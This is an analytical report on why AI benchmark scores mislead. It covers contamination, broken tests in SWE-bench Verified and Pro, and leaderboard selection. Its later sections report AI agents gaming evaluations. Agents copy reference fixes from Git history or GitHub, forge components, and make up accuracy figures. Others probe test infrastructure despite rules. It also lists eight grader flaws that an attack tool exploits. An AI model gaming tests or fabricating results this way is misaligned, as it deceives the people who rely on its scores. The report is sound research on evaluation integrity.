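Another method is to write a parallel test and see whether scores drop. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. In the preprint's own runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation would cause such a drop, but so would changes that made the tasks harder. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison group that cannot have seen the originals, such as programmers new to both sets. A parallel test also misses contamination that affects both versions equally, such as when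 both draw on the same published sources.

Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on items published before and after its training cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests memorisation. But newer items may be harder, and the developer may not disclose the cutoff or may have added later data in a final stage of training. The comparison also misses distributional contamination, because a new item can follow an old template.

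### How GPQA questions got into Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model. The consortium reported a GPQA Diamond score 9.6 points above that of an Nvidia model with the same architecture. People who examined the published training data then found that it contained rephrased GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German.

According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium had meant to teach the model the test formats using only practice questions rephrased from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its whole test set has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions.

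The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain within the normal range for other tests, and nothing looked wrong during training. If its true accuracy had stayed at 32.3%, perfect recall of about 16% of the questions would explain the whole rise. Real learning could also explain it, and only a second training run without the rephrased questions could show how much each contributed.

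The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. The ranking did not change. It also found that test items from three more benchmarks had entered the data in the same way, though it had not used those benchmarks to evaluate the model. The Decoder reports that a separate evaluation on secret questions confirmed the results, but the company that ran it belongs to the consortium.

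The consortium now screens its training data for overlap with its tests, and its software may use only the portions of each dataset that are on an approved list. The second rule probably matters more, because rephrased questions often escape screening. Outsiders found the error because the training data were public. If a developer with secret data made the same mistake, outsiders could examine only the model's behaviour, and a probe for exact matches would probably miss rephrased questions.

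### Faulty items and the noise ceiling

Faulty items mostly lower scores, as they did on CORE-Bench Hard. If a share e of the items rejects correct answers, the noise ceiling is 1 − e, and a model with true accuracy p scores about (1 − e)p. With 10% faulty items, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81%. Once somebody corrects the answer key, the same model scores 90%. Anyone who compares the two scores without noticing the correction will mistake the nine-point rise for progress.

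A score can also rise because a model learns the errors in a benchmark's answer key. The noise ceiling is the score a model would get if it answered every question correctly but was marked down wherever the key is wrong. Sound reasoning rarely leads to the same mistakes as the key, so a model that scores well above this ceiling has probably seen the key. It may instead share a common misconception with the question's author, or have made some lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. This check works only after an audit has established the ceiling.

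In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. An error lowers the noise ceiling only if it causes the grader to reject a correct solution, so the old ceiling was not necessarily 58%. Other errors, such as a missing condition, could make a problem easier. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not comparable, and some failures on the old version may have been due to faulty problems.

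An audit of Humanity's Last Exam found that about 30% of its biology and chemistry answers were faulty. If every faulty answer causes a correct response to be marked wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 70% in those subjects. The audit doesn't show what such a model would score on the whole exam. Auditors can also be wrong, especially about obscure questions on which the literature disagrees.

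Selecting test questions for difficulty can increase the share that have errors. Suppose 100 people each submit a question, five of the questions have wrong answers in the key, and the organisers keep only the questions that a current model fails. If the model solves 80% of the 95 sound questions, 19 of them remain. All five faulty questions also remain, as long as the model's answers never match the wrong ones in the key. The share of faulty questions has then risen from 5% to 21%, even though every author was equally careful.

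Errors and contamination can affect the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both as reasons for abandoning a coding test.

### Choosing the best of many

Even with clean data and a perfect answer key, a reported score can be too high if a team tests many versions of a system and reports the best result. Suppose a team builds 100 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on the same 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The team can therefore expect a best score of about 84.5%, 4.5 points above the version's true accuracy.

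The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from 2.8 points for 10 to 5.8 for 1,000. It shrinks quickly as the test gets longer. With 50,000 items, the best of 100 versions would score less than half a point too high. The excess is also smaller when the versions resemble each other and fail on the same items. If their scores have a 0.75 correlation, the excess on 500 items falls from 4.5 points to about 2.2. But a team that studies each score before deciding what to change next may fit the test faster than one that only picks a winner at the end. Some developers select versions this way deliberately, but doing so inflates the score even when they don't intend it to.

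Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, offers a way to measure the effect. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If entrants had fitted their systems to the public part, their scores on the private part would be lower. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

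"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little sign of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely overall. In the other one, the public and private test data came from different populations. Selecting submissions by public score should matter most among the top 10%. In the four competitions with the most entries, the gap in that group was about one percentage point at most, and in one of them the private scores were higher. Larger gaps appeared in two competitions with very little test data, one with 90 public test items and the other with about 4,000 recordings from seven people.

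Large test sets explain part of this result. One of the four biggest competitions had 59,657 public test items, 24,532 submissions and top accuracies of around 55%. Even if all those submissions had been equally good and independent, the best public score would have been only about 0.8 points too high, so the study could hardly have found a large effect there.

A speech recognition competition is more informative, because it had only 3,171 public items and over 24,000 submissions. Its top entries still did slightly better on the private items. Neither case is strong evidence about language model benchmarks with only a few hundred questions. Kaggle entrants also received a fixed training set and never saw the test answers, whereas the answers to many language model benchmarks are on the web.

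### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues that absolute scores were never the most useful result. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he observes that image classifiers' accuracy changes even between similar datasets, while their ranking mostly stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

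In that experiment, every model was trained on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own data and often keep them secret, so one model may have been trained far more for the test than another. Hardt draws this distinction and warns that a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". The contamination formula also implies that the ranking is reliable only if the models have memorised similar shares of the test. Among the four base models in the preprint, the share of HumanEval that each could reproduce from memory ranged from 6.7% to 96.3%.

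Rankings have nevertheless survived some checks. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the modified programming tasks, though its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Soofi S kept its place after the consortium removed GPQA, one of many benchmarks. ERNIE's position is much less certain. Even if the probe caught every memorised item, ERNIE's average without the leak could be anywhere from 68.55 to 85.17, a range that includes the original scores of all three other models.

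Language model rankings often combine many tasks, and Hardt points out that adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the leaderboard orders models by average rank. A leads with ranks of 1, 1 and 2, while B has 2, 2 and 1. Now two weaker models join. They take the bottom two places on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay the same, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how much each task should count.

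To make comparisons fairer, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that models with little earlier training on the task could catch up. Outsiders may not have the access needed to train closed models this way, and the extra training would not erase test answers that a model had already memorised.

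## Why was the leading coding benchmark abandoned, and then its replacement?

Faulty tests, contamination and copied answers affected SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that developers have used most to show how well their models write software. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version with human-screened tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, but it retracted that recommendation in July.

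### How a bug report becomes a test

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reports a problem there (an issue), and a programmer proposes a change that fixes it (a pull request), usually with new tests. Each task consists of an issue that a pull request resolved and the project's code from before the fix.

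An agent receives the issue text and the old code, then writes its own change, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the original fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. A patch counts only if it passes both sets.

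This design is weak because the programmers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read.

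To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault. That eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

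OpenAI had a safety reason for the work. It used SWE-bench as one indicator of whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy, and impossible tasks made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that models had probably seen the public code in training.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

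The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to make a diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, read the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The original fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention this function, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error.

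In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the description. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library sympy fixed three separate problems with one function. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all the other tasks were sound, and nobody could pass the flawed ones without leaked knowledge, a perfect solver would complete 418 tasks and score 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points below this ceiling.

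The ceiling is approximate because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks and because an agent can sometimes guess what a strict test requires. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a score that requires passing at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks.

A model can pass hidden tests by recalling details that the task does not state. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

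OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task, for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix for one task after being given a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by another fix and reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash also recited a fix. GPT-5 had access to the reference fixes and could have given hints, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so the results show that solutions had leaked into all three developers' models, but not how much this raised their scores.

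Passing the tests was also weaker evidence of good code than it seemed. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review patches for three of the 12 projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. They objected to the style of some patches, but others did not fix the problem. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the original human fixes when they reviewed them without knowing the source. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the acceptance rate for AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

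### From 23% to 80% on SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and harder benchmark with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some tasks could take a professional programmer days. The public set has 731 tasks, and the rest are private. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes two precautions. The public code has copyleft licences, which generally require modified versions to be distributed on the same terms. Scale expected this to keep the code out of commercial training data. Human experts also added requirements to each task so that agents would know what the tests checked. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3%.

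OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro mainly because its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Other organisations were also moving to it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark.

Within eight months, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited Pro, as it had Verified. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding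 evaluations* summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true number could be higher.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space, while the hidden test expected two.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

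If no system could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on Pro would have been about 70%. The best system scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. The agent pipeline found only 531 sound tasks, so by that count the system must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers found only 482 sound tasks, which raises that minimum to 105.

Weak tests account for some of these passes, because they make a broken task too easy rather than too hard. In one Pro task, an agent had to add a cache, a store for frequently used data. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a version that never stored or returned anything would pass. But weak tests cannot explain all the passes. The agent pipeline identified them as the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers did so in about 69 (9.4%). Both counts are well below the minimum number of broken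 tasks that the best system passed.

Agents can also guess what a strict test requires, since they often choose the same name or error message as the original programmer. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) identified tasks in Verified whose tests go beyond the description. The top 30 public submissions still solved 31% of these tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The 31% may include memorised answers.

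Finally, an agent can look up the fix during the test. Programmers track changes to code with Git, a tool that keeps every earlier version. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public Pro environments could still contain versions from after the task's starting point, including the fixed version. An agent could display them with ordinary Git commands.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, by deleting the later versions and rerunning eight models. No model's score improved, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.6 fell by 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

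Agents with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from the site on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Losing the other 114 lowers its score on the public set by 15.6 points. Chance variation between runs probably explains only a little of that loss. When a separate project blocked such leaks on another test, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. OpenAI does not say whether the system that scored 80.3% could reach the fixes in either way.

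### OpenAI's interests and the other audits

OpenAI sells models that compete on these leaderboards, so its verdicts need checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a strategic motive for dropping Verified, since contamination can make rivals look better. The article wrongly applies the 59.4% figure to all 500 tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction of Pro came on July 8, in the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

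OpenAI also had reason to be unhappy with its results on Pro. In Artificial Analysis's coding index, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in mid-June, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Several facts count against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI had helped to build Verified, and its audit found leaked solutions in its own model. OpenAI recommended Pro about eight months after Fortune (2025) reported that the company was winding down its work with Scale, which had just made a deal with OpenAI's competitor Meta. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro several weeks before OpenAI did, because some models had copied fixes from Git's record of past changes. A commercial motive could explain when OpenAI published, but the tasks are public and other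 researchers have found faults in them too.

Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University ran the largest outside check. They gave two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, the description and tests of every task, and asked whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The check still depends partly on OpenAI, because many of the known examples came from the company's 2024 screening.

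Aggarwal and Hu then tested the verdicts by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks in Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Crediting all the newly passing patches would give each of the top 30 submissions between 33 and 60 more tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

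An earlier review of Verified was much more favorable. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. They estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was in error.

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Tasks with faults | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
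| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 500 | 117 | 23% (strict tests only) |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | Pro | 286 | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Pro | 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 731 | 258 | 35% (strict tests only) |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | 731 | 480 | 66% (any repair or removal) |

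Much of the disagreement about Verified is over what an agent should be able to work out from the surrounding code. For example, if that code always uses a certain type of error, a test that requires it may be fair even though the issue does not mention it. Brand and Denain note that reviewers who give more weight to such conventions would find fewer faults. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not see the surrounding code, which may have led them to flag some fair tests. The audits of Pro agree more closely, and even by the lowest count, more than a quarter of its tasks are broken.

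*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. As a result, nobody can yet compare OpenAI's judgements with the others task by task.

### The repair by Pro's makers

Scale AI responded in detail in October 2026 with SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it produced with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, but they changed far more than 30% of the 731 public tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89. That total of 480 includes 228 repaired tasks whose main problem was in the grading software or the test environment, so it is not a count of unfair tasks. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions.

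Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When a test was flawed, they corrected the task's instructions rather than the test, and dropped the task if that was not enough. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve each corrected task from the new instructions. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac and, if an application's name was unreadable, to use the name of its folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system had solved this task in the team's runs on the old version. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

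The new grading procedure blocks internet access while the agent works, removes later versions from the Git history and runs the tests on a fresh copy of the code. The fresh copy matters because some agents that could not download a software component had forged one outside their patch, and the old procedure would have accepted the forgery.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing only four. Most of the failures that had made Pro look difficult for the best models were evidently faults in the benchmark, although the score could also reflect memorization. The original fixes were public before developers trained these models, and blocking the internet does not remove what a model has already learned. Either way, the repaired benchmark left almost no room for higher scores when it appeared. On a set of 51 harder tasks, the systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%, but Dan and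 colleagues acknowledge that this set does not separate the four best.

### Coding evaluations in late 2026

OpenAI named no successor to Pro in July but called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically to test models. No single benchmark has taken over. Verified remains in wide use, and *TestJack*, an October 2026 study of coding benchmarks, still calls it the "de facto standard" for coding agents. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but continues to report scores, from runs without access to the internet or later Git history.

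Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, has also needed repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of version 2.0 that examined defects in 28 tasks. The maintainers released the accepted corrections as version 2.1.

Developers also rely more on their own tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", and Cursor, which makes a code editor, promotes its models with CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check the scores. The faults in Verified and Pro came to light because outsiders could read the tasks and run the tests.

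## How do developers and models obtain scores they have not earned?

Some agents raised their scores on SWE-Bench Pro by copying published fixes rather than by programming better. Developers can also raise a score by choosing which version of a model to enter and which software to run it in. Some of those choices are legitimate because customers also benefit from them.

### Private variants on LMArena

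The website LMArena ranks chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before it released its Llama 4 models. Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, as it does on a fixed test. If 27 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of chance by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

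LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, that it had announced this policy publicly, and that a released model keeps collecting votes, so the effect of early luck fades. This answers the complaint about luck if the published score eventually depends mostly on new votes. The paper's other complaint is that developers with many entries also collect more of the site's prompts and votes and can train on them, an advantage that new votes would not remove. When Singh and colleagues added such data to a model's training, its win rate roughly doubled on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the site's prompts. LMArena objected that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. The size of the advantage on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown.

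When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model that people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable model, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its rules. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test sets.

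Testing 27 variants to choose a product is defensible, since some variants are better and users get the one that wins. Publishing the winner's original score is a mild form of gaming, and a fresh round of votes can correct the score. The Llama 4 entry was worse. Voters did prefer the experimental version, so its score was accurate, but that score supported no claim about the model Meta released.

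### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can change a score much more than luck can. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive puzzle benchmark, with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI advertised 99.9%. That run used an adapter with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material from a long session that remains available to the model.

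An adapter can improve a system's real ability. A system that remembers which rules it has discovered is better at exploring a new game, and customers who can use the same features will get the same benefit. ARC Prize also published both scores and identified the harness used for each. OpenAI reported at least one weak result too, ranking Astra last on Humanity's Last Exam in its tables.

If the 99.9% is compared with a rival's score from the Standard harness, readers can easily mistake the 37-point difference between Astra's two runs for a difference between models. In a fair comparison, every model runs on the same harness, or every developer uses its best one and the report states this. It would also help to test the adapter on tasks unlike ARC-AGI-3, because if it doesn't improve results there, the developer has fitted the software to the test.

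### Why training can teach a model to satisfy the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For code or mathematics, the grader is usually a program. The reward depends only on the grader's score, so a trick that gets a high score is rewarded as much as a correct solution. NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that score well.

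Training can quickly make a rare shortcut common. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has two ways to do a task. The honest method passes 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, but the model uses the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. If each round of training increases the use of each method in proportion to its success, the odds of choosing the shortcut triple every round, and after five rounds the model takes it in 71% of attempts. If the honest method also passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would not become more common. The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks that a model cannot yet do properly. Real training is more complicated, because the model also gets better at the honest method and developers can penalise shortcuts that they notice.

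*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs, with shortcuts available along the way. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly to imitate examples and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero found that an automatic check only confirmed that a report contained accuracy figures, so it made the figures up.

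The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Such training also does not always lead to shortcuts, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in the same experiment. But models with shortcut rates near zero on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions, as the simple example would predict.

### What a determined attacker can do to a benchmark

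Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, set out to learn how far an agent could get on popular benchmarks by cheating alone. They studied known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader works |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution during the test |
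| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent supplied |
| Open to persuasion | Text inside an answer can sway a language model that acts as judge |
| Weak matching | The grader looks for words that a wrong answer can also contain |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Meeting some easier condition earns full marks |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
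| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than its task requires |

BenchJack is a coding agent that audits benchmarks. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for the eight kinds of flaw, and then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real test.

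Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks, which covered programming, web browsing, desktop software and the command line. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Many flaws are harmless on their own; for example, an agent's internet access matters little until somebody publishes the answers.

These scores show what is possible rather than how models usually behave, because BenchJack is instructed to break a benchmark and studies its code in advance. An ordinary agent starts with a task and may never look at the grader. Still, a perfect score on any of the nine benchmarks is poor evidence of ability unless somebody has checked how the agent got it.

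BenchJack can also repair benchmarks. One part of the system attacks, another patches the flaw, and the attacker tries again. On four benchmarks, this cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, the attacker could find no more flaws in WebArena, which tests web browsing, or OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. Wang and colleagues picked these four because their basic design was sound, so the other benchmarks may need rebuilding. A stronger model may also find flaws that BenchJack missed.

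Thaman tested ways to reduce shortcuts by agents that nobody had told to cheat. Simple measures, such as removing files the agents didn't need, lowered the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before.

### How often models cheat in ordinary runs

Published estimates of how often models cheat range from less than 1% to well over half. Two of these estimates are for the same benchmark, Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag.

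In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the centre's old test logs for cheating. Agents had solved a Cybench exercise by cheating in 0.3% of logs, mostly by finding walkthroughs online. On an internal test of known software vulnerabilities, the figure was 4.8%. There, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported a far higher rate. Kouremetis works for the security company Dreadnode, and the tests ran on its platform. He gave 22 models 23 Cybench exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model and a program checked every run for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Counting failed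 attempts as well, they cheated in 33.0% of runs.

The gap between 0.3% and 33.0% is partly because Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating. The equivalent figure for Kouremetis is 15.4% of runs, the difference between 41.5% and 26.1%. In another 17.6% of runs, the models cheated but still failed.

That still leaves a fifty-fold difference, for which there are several likely reasons:

- *Opportunity.* Kouremetis gave every agent tools for searching the web, and solutions to these exercises are online. CAISI's agents reached the internet through their coding tools.
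- *Detection.* Hamin and Edelman call their figures lower bounds. Kouremetis's several rounds of checking probably caught more.
- *Attribution.* CAISI counted solutions that were due to cheating. Kouremetis counted any pass that showed signs of it, although the model might have solved some of those exercises honestly.
- *Models.* Many of the 22 models were newer than anything in CAISI's logs.

Neither audit varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. In the runs without special instructions, the models were free to search the web and had not been told the rules. A model that looked up a published solution in those runs was therefore not clearly breaking a rule, although doing so still ruins the measurement.

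The runs with stricter instructions avoid this problem. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions, announced monitoring and threatened automatic failure. They reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a clear rule could stop most of it. Eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating, which the rules clearly forbade. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, which can do more damage. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI models taking a hacking test attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

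Four models cheated more under some anti-cheating prompts than without them. This may be chance, because each model attempted only 23 exercises per set of instructions, so one more case of cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating rates close to the 8.5% when it tested five models on cyber exercises with clear rules. The models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

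### Planted shortcuts

Some researchers plant a shortcut in the task and count how many agents take it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tables of made-up data and told them to build the best predictor they could. The agents could see their score on a public test set, but a second, hidden test set lacked the shortcut.

In one of the three tasks, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or one device, and the number to predict was

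target = (part predictable from the features) + (fixed offset for the source) + noise.

In one task, an agent could not work out a source's offset from the features. But the public test set contained the same sources as the training data, so the agent could estimate the offset by averaging a source's past values. This gave excellent scores on the public set but failed on the hidden set, where all the sources were new. In another task, the training data contained near-copies of test rows. The last task had random labels, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

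Across all the tasks, two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on the one with random labels. The two judges agreed in 93.6% of cases, and an outside model that regraded the runs classified 59.5% as reward hacking, so unreliable grading doesn't explain the high rate.

The definition of cheating is more open to dispute. If a company wants predictions about its existing customers, averaging each customer's past values is good practice. The basic instructions were to get a high public score and did not mention new customers, so it is hard to call an agent dishonest for following them.

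Half of the runs added a rule warning against exactly this kind of shortcut, but the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. Six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem in the great majority of their hacking runs. The 54.0% figure is the better one to quote because those agents had been warned.

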